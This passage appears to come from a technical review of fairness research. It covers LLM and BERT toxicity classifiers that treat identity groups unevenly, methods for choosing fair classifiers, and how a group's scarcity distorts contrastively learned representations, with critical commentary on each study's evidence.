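The test groups are small, especially on HateXplain, where 468 test posts mention religion. If 200 of these were benign and a classifier wrongly flagged 20% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. Because the equalized odds gap is the larger of two absolute differences, noise also tends to inflate it, and even a perfectly fair classifier would rarely score zero. So differences of a few hundredths between models are weak evidence. The swing of 0.19 in DeBERTa-large is harder to attribute to noise, since every version was tested on the same posts, though it might be smaller on a larger test set.

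The labels are noisy too, and Baldini's team disagreed with some of them when they inspected them. If annotators called harmless remarks about Muslims toxic, a classifier that copied their prejudice would look accurate and fair.

### Current models and identical sentences

Comments that mention religion also differ from other comments in topic and tone, so the mention itself may not have caused the gap. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by using HateCheck, a suite of short English test sentences. They took 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and made seven versions of each that differed only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

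The researchers instructed four current large language models to classify hate speech, without fine-tuning them. On the full suite, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. For each hateful template, they then compared errors on the version about women with the average for the other six groups. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women more often by 8.3 percentage points, DeepSeek Flash by 4.4 and GLM-5.3-Flash by 1.6. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women, although it had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four. As with the older classifiers, overall accuracy did not reliably indicate how evenly a model treated the groups.

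The models' written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of its cause.

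Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably help. The differences fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with both no improvement and an improvement of about four points. For immigrants, whom the definition does not list, Hy4's excess of missed hate rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

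GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On templates that were identical across groups, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Some of the gaps in the toxicity study could also arise because its groups contain different sentences.

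Wang and Song tested four models, all from providers based in China, on artificial sentences in one language. They did not measure the size of the effect on real comments or in models from American companies.

### Choosing a classifier by accuracy and fairness

Since accurate classifiers can differ so much in fairness, a platform has to compare candidates on both. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, propose a way to do this while the classifiers are already at work. They rate each one by

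accuracy − λ · gap − cost,

where λ is the weight that the platform puts on fairness. The method keeps a probability distribution for each classifier's accuracy and for the share of comments it flags in each group. For every new comment it draws a value from each distribution, computes the ratings and sends the comment to the classifier with the highest one. It then updates that classifier's distributions. A classifier with a short record has wide distributions, so it sometimes draws a high rating and gets another trial. Rare groups slow the process down, because the method needs enough comments from each group to estimate the gap.

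The team tested the method on 56 older language models and 2,000 comments, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning White people. When only accuracy counted, the method did an average of 1.9 percentage points worse than always using the best model over 50,000 draws from these comments, while taking turns among the models did 16.7 points worse. When only fairness counted, the gaps were 0.5 and 12.9 points, respectively.

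The method can reward a filter that never flags anything. The tests measure fairness by the gap in statistical parity, and four models tie for fairest with a gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 70.6%. A filter that flags nothing would have exactly the same accuracy, because 29.4% of the comments are toxic. The most accurate model reached only 72.2%. Switching to equalized odds would not expose such a filter, because its gap is zero by that measure too. Balanced accuracy would expose it, because it would score only 50%, and a platform that adopts the method should probably use balanced accuracy in place of plain accuracy.

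The figures people see matter just as much when they choose a classifier. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, including Yurochkin, asked 24 machine learning practitioners to pick one of three BERT toxicity classifiers for an imaginary social network and surveyed them about their reasons. One classifier was a standard model, one was trained for individual fairness with SenSeI, and one was trained for group fairness. After seeing only accuracy figures, 21 of the 24 chose the standard model. After seeing results for groups, 12 chose the group-fair model and 10 the standard one. After seeing how the verdict on a sentence changed with the identity word in it, 16 chose the individually fair model. After running their own experiments, 11 preferred the individually fair model, 9 the standard one and 4 the group-fair one. The ten who stayed with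 the standard model after the group results wanted to catch abuse of minorities, but that model correctly passed only 59.5% of harmless comments containing one set of identity words. Everyone saw the figures in the same order, so some of the switching may reflect practice or a wish to respond to the latest information.

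## What scarcity of a group does to learned representations: controlled experiments and a model

Baldini's team built every toxicity classifier on a language model that had already learned representations from unlabelled text. In their study of scarce groups, Maity and colleagues ask whether unequal treatment can begin while a model is learning representations, before anyone has chosen labels or a decision to make.

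### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains a model on pairs of inputs that match. In SimCLR, a method for images, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. Training moves the vectors of the two copies together and pushes the vectors of other photographs away. If v and v⁺ are the vectors of the two copies, the loss is

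−log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / Σ exp(v·v′/τ) ],

where the sum runs over v⁺ and the vectors of the other photographs. All vectors have length one, so v·v′ is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ controls how much the nearest vectors dominate the push.

This loss does not use class labels. It pushes apart the representations of two different automobile photographs, just as it does those of an automobile and a frog. Automobiles still end up near one another because the network picks up features they share. If the data contain very few automobiles, learning what separates them from trucks does little to reduce the loss.

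### Cutting one class to 1%

Maity and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. They kept a random 50 images (1%) from one class and all the images from the other nine. They trained a SimCLR model on the reduced data and compared it with a model trained on the balanced data, repeating the experiment ten times.

Their measure of representation harm starts from the distance between two classes, which is the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of images with one from each class. The harm ratio is

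distance after the cut / distance with balanced data,

so a value below 1 means that the classes have moved closer together.

The lowest ratio was 0.78, between automobiles and trucks when automobiles were scarce. When trucks were scarce, the ratio for that pair was 0.832. The two ratios for deer and horses were 0.852 and 0.953, and those for airplanes and ships were 0.887 and 0.94. SimSiam, which pulls matching copies together but does not push different photographs apart, gave 0.834 and 0.882 for automobiles and trucks.

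Only the number of images in one class changed, so this is good evidence that scarcity causes the movement. The study calls the movement "collapse", which is too strong for a distance that shrank by 22%. What kind of similarity matters is also unclear. Airplanes and ships both tend to appear against blue backgrounds, and deer and horses against green ones, so the network may be grouping some of these classes by background.

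### A model of why similar groups merge

To explain the pattern, Maity and colleagues use a stochastic block model, a standard way to generate random networks. Group k makes up a share πₖ of all items, and an item from group k is linked to an item from group j with probability αₖⱼ. A link means training treats the two items as similar.

Theorem 3.2 describes the best possible vectors as the number of items grows without limit. All members of group k then have the same vector hₖ, a phenomenon called neural collapse. The group vectors minimise

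−Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ (hₖ·hⱼ)/τ + Σₖ πₖ log Σⱼ πⱼ exp(hₖ·hⱼ/τ),

where wₖⱼ = πⱼαₖⱼ / Σᵢ πᵢαₖᵢ is the share of group k's links that lead to group j. The first part rewards closeness between linked groups. The second penalises closeness, especially to large groups.

The weights wₖⱼ show why scarcity matters. Suppose automobiles, trucks and frogs are equally common. Two items from the same group have a link with probability 0.8, an automobile and a truck with probability 0.4, and frogs have no links to either. A third of the automobiles' links then lead to trucks. If automobiles shrink to 2% of the data and the other groups have 49% each, the share becomes

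0.49 × 0.4 / (0.49 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.8) = 92%.

Hardly any automobiles remain for an automobile to link to, so nearly all of its links pull it towards trucks.

In the proof, the random links average out to their probabilities when there are enough items, so the pull depends only on each group's average vector. Jensen's inequality, which compares the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, then implies that the push is smallest when every member's vector equals that average.

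The team simulated three groups, with links only between the first two, and cut the first group from 64 items to 16 and then to 4. The cosine between the linked groups rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and then to 0.83. These cosines imply harm ratios of 0.30/0.48 = 0.63 and 0.17/0.48 = 0.35, although the study gives the first as 0.48. Solving the theorem's formula directly, the team found that if the probability of a link between the two groups is 0.4, their representations become identical once the scarce group falls below 1/64 of the data, but if it is 0.1, they stay far apart.

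The scarce class in the photograph experiment made up about 0.1% of the data, far less than 1/64, but its distance to the nearest class fell by just 22%. The model therefore explains the direction of the effect much better than its size. Maity and colleagues also point to dogs, which they consider unconnected to the other classes and whose classification suffers least when they are scarce. This is a strange example because CIFAR10 also contains cats, which image classifiers often confuse with dogs.

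The theorem assumes that any input can receive any vector, which leaves out the network's architecture and the training process. It also assumes the similarity between groups instead of deriving it. In SimCLR, the only matching pairs are copies of the same photograph, so no pair links an automobile to a truck. Any such link has to come from the network, which the model omits. SimSiam shows the same pattern even though its loss doesn't push representations apart, so the loss in the theorem cannot be the whole explanation.

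The result depends heavily on the links. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) assumes that matching inputs always belong to the same class. It too finds that each class shrinks to a single vector. But with one large class and several equally rare ones, the rare classes merge with each other once the imbalance passes a threshold. On this account, a rare group's closest neighbour could be another rare group that it hardly resembles.

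Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, analyse the training process itself. They follow a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as it learns from inputs that mix common and rare features. How strongly its neurons learn a feature is proportional to how often that feature occurs relative to the most common one. Imbalance also means that fewer neurons specialise in a single feature, so rare features tend to get mixed with others. This is closer to what happens in a real network, though the transformer is still a simplified one.

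### How much harm passes through the representation

Maity and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to test whether closer vectors lead to worse decisions. This method splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the intermediate variable is the representation, and the outcome is how often a linear classifier trained on labeled representations mistakes one class for another.

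The experiment compared three classifiers. The first used balanced data both to learn the representation and to train the final stage. The second used a representation learned from data in which automobiles were scarce, but its final stage was trained with balanced labels. The third was trained with scarce automobiles at both stages.

Scarcity at both stages raised the share of automobiles classified as trucks by 79.8 percentage points. Scarcity in the representation alone raised it by 6.2 points, about 8% of that increase. The rest appeared only when labelled automobiles were scarce too. This is unsurprising because the final classifier learned from three quarters of the CIFAR10 test set, or about 750 images per class, and a cut to 1% leaves seven or eight images of automobiles.

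The study is right that representation harm is "partly responsible" for allocation harm, but its share is small in this example. The 8% figure also depends on the order in which the combinations are compared. The team did not test the fourth combination, a balanced representation with scarce labels. If that combination had raised the error by 60 points, one could equally credit the representation with the remaining 19.8.

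The figures for balanced labels are more useful in practice because they show the loss a developer would still inherit after downloading a ready-made representation and balancing the labels. Each of the six classes in the main results lost between 7.9 and 15.5 points of accuracy when it had been scarce in the representation's training data. With SimSiam, the share of automobiles classified as trucks rose by 14.5 points, more than twice the rise with SimCLR.

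These experiments show that scarcity during representation learning lowers later accuracy. They are weaker evidence that similar classes merging is the cause, because the analysis swaps the whole representation, so the measured effect includes every way in which it got worse. The errors do concentrate in the pairs of classes that moved closer together, but deer lost the most accuracy even though automobiles had moved closest to their neighbouring class.

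### Women and men in 400,000 biographies

Maity and colleagues also examined data in which the imbalance arose naturally. They used the dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019), which contains about 400,000 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, with each person's gender inferred from pronouns. They trained BERT on these biographies with SimCSE, a contrastive method for text that passes the same text through the network twice, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and treats the two results as a matching pair.

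No balanced version of these data exists to compare with, so the team used a different ratio. For female attorneys, it is

distance to female paralegals / distance to male attorneys.

The ratio was 0.94, so female attorneys lay closer to women in a related, lower-status job than to men in their own. It was 0.95 for female surgeons and dentists and for female architects and interior designers, and 0.97 for male nurses and dentists.

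These ratios are only slightly below 1, and scarcity may not be the cause. The two groups in the numerator share a pronoun, while those in the denominator do not, so any representation that distinguishes "she" from "he" will tend to lower the ratios.

The team then trained a classifier to predict occupations, weighting the examples so that women and men counted equally within each occupation. Its decisions did not reflect the closeness of female attorneys to female paralegals. Maity and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses only the features that help it predict occupations, while the distance depends on all the features.

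The classifier's errors did differ by gender for surgeons. It recognised women and men about equally often, but when it was wrong, it tended to mistake the women for dentists and the men for physicians. Comparing only its accuracy on surgeons would miss this.

Paralegals make up about 0.4% of the data, and the classifier recognised only 14% of the women and 11% of the men. It labelled 66% of the women and 61% of the men as attorneys, an occupation about twenty times as common. The recognition rates for women and men differ by only three points, so a group fairness measure would look good here even though the classifier gets most paralegals wrong.

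Reweighting to give the genders equal weight largely removed the gender gap for nurses but only narrowed it for DJs and models. Also giving the occupations equal weight mostly fixed the errors on interior designers and reduced those on paralegals, but had little further effect on gender gaps.

### Do distances predict decisions?

The attorneys are an example of a wider problem. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. A common test of their bias measures, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. They made embeddings more and less biased by this test, used them to build hundreds of systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how unequally these systems performed.

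They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. The clearest positive correlation was for pronouns, where both measures concern gender and jobs, but it appeared with only one of the two kinds of embedding. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for missed hate speech was positive when they altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the training text.

Part of the problem was that the two measures often concerned different biases, such as school subjects in one and professions in the other. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) took the words for the vector test from the same data as the decisions and found moderate to high correlations in some settings and little or none in others. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a measure that had correlated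 strongly with biased decisions no longer did so (r² = 0.025) when computed on a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that even on the biographies, some measures of bias inside language models correlate strongly with biased predictions and others much less.

Maity and colleagues measured distances and errors on the same classes of the same dataset, which makes a link between the two easier to find. Their harm ratio is a reasonable warning sign in that setting, but a low ratio on one dataset would be a poor basis for predicting unfair decisions on another.

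### Is learning with labels any fairer?

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, found that training on labels from the start usually leaves a model more vulnerable to imbalance than self-supervised learning does. Self-supervised methods, which include contrastive learning, create their own training signal from unlabelled data. The team trained both kinds of model on balanced and imbalanced image sets of the same size, and imbalance reduced accuracy less for the self-supervised models in every configuration.

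Liu and colleagues' explanation is that labels make a model ignore useful information. Suppose cars and vans are common and differ in height, while fire engines are rare and stand out by their colour. A model trained on labels needs only height to separate cars from vans, and it sees too few fire engines to learn much about colour. A self-supervised model learns about colour from the cars and vans, which vary in colour, and can later use this to recognise fire engines. They proved a result of this kind for a simple three-class example.

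This is compatible with the harm Maity and colleagues found, because they compared contrastive models with each other, not with supervised ones. Liu and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over all classes. If one class in ten loses 15.5 points and the others lose nothing, the average falls by only 1.55 points.

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, looked at demographic groups in three sets of health and behaviour data. They computed ratios between groups, such as the ratio of false positive rates, and averaged how far they were from 1. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the average deviation was 0.24 with supervised learning and 0.21 with the best self-supervised model, which performed slightly worse than the supervised one. They found no significant difference for telling sleep from waking.

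The largest reported improvement, 30%, was in detecting depression. But both models barely beat guessing on that task, scoring 0.534 and 0.524 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The intensive care result is therefore better evidence, and its gain is modest. With both kinds of learning, performance also differed more from the average in smaller groups.

### Attempts to repair the representation

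Maity and colleagues suggest giving scarce groups more weight in the contrastive loss and changing which inputs count as similar. Both changes require group labels, but contrastive learning is attractive mainly because it can use web data without them.

Boosted contrastive learning avoids this requirement. As Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization*, networks learn rare kinds of input more slowly, so a persistently high loss suggests that an example is rare. The method keeps a running average of each example's loss and alters the copies of an example more strongly when its average is high. The copies are then harder to match, so the network has to extract more information from the example.

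When Maity and colleagues tried it, the harm ratio for scarce automobiles and trucks rose from 0.78 to 0.829, about a fifth of the way to 1, so most of the movement between the classes remained. With balanced labels, automobiles still lost 5.3 points of accuracy and trucks 3.7.

Pruning, another method that needs no group labels, temporarily switches off the weakest neurons during training. According to Liao and colleagues, most of these neurons respond to rare features. Examples with such features then have a higher loss and a larger influence on the next update. In their model, this can make the network learn rare features with the same order of strength as common ones.

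Newer fairness methods mostly use group labels. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025), a method for tabular data, pairs each person from the advantaged group who has a good outcome with someone from the disadvantaged group who also has one, such as a high-earning man with a high-earning woman. It pairs everyone else with someone from their own group who has the same outcome. The loss in *FairNet* (2025) pulls minority examples towards the average vector of majority examples with the same label, and away from those with a different label.

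*Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that requires the sensitive attribute for only a small part of the data. A second network learns to guess the attribute from the vectors, while the main network learns to prevent this. If the main network succeeds completely, any classifier that uses only these vectors satisfies statistical parity, though not necessarily equalized odds.

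These methods deliberately bring groups closer together, while Maity and colleagues treat a scarce group's move towards a similar one as harm. The two aims can be compatible, because moving female surgeons towards male surgeons and away from dentists would correct the pattern in the biographies. But a medical model that could not distinguish women from men might miss symptoms that differ between them. Somebody has to decide which differences to keep, as they do when choosing the distance used in individual fairness.
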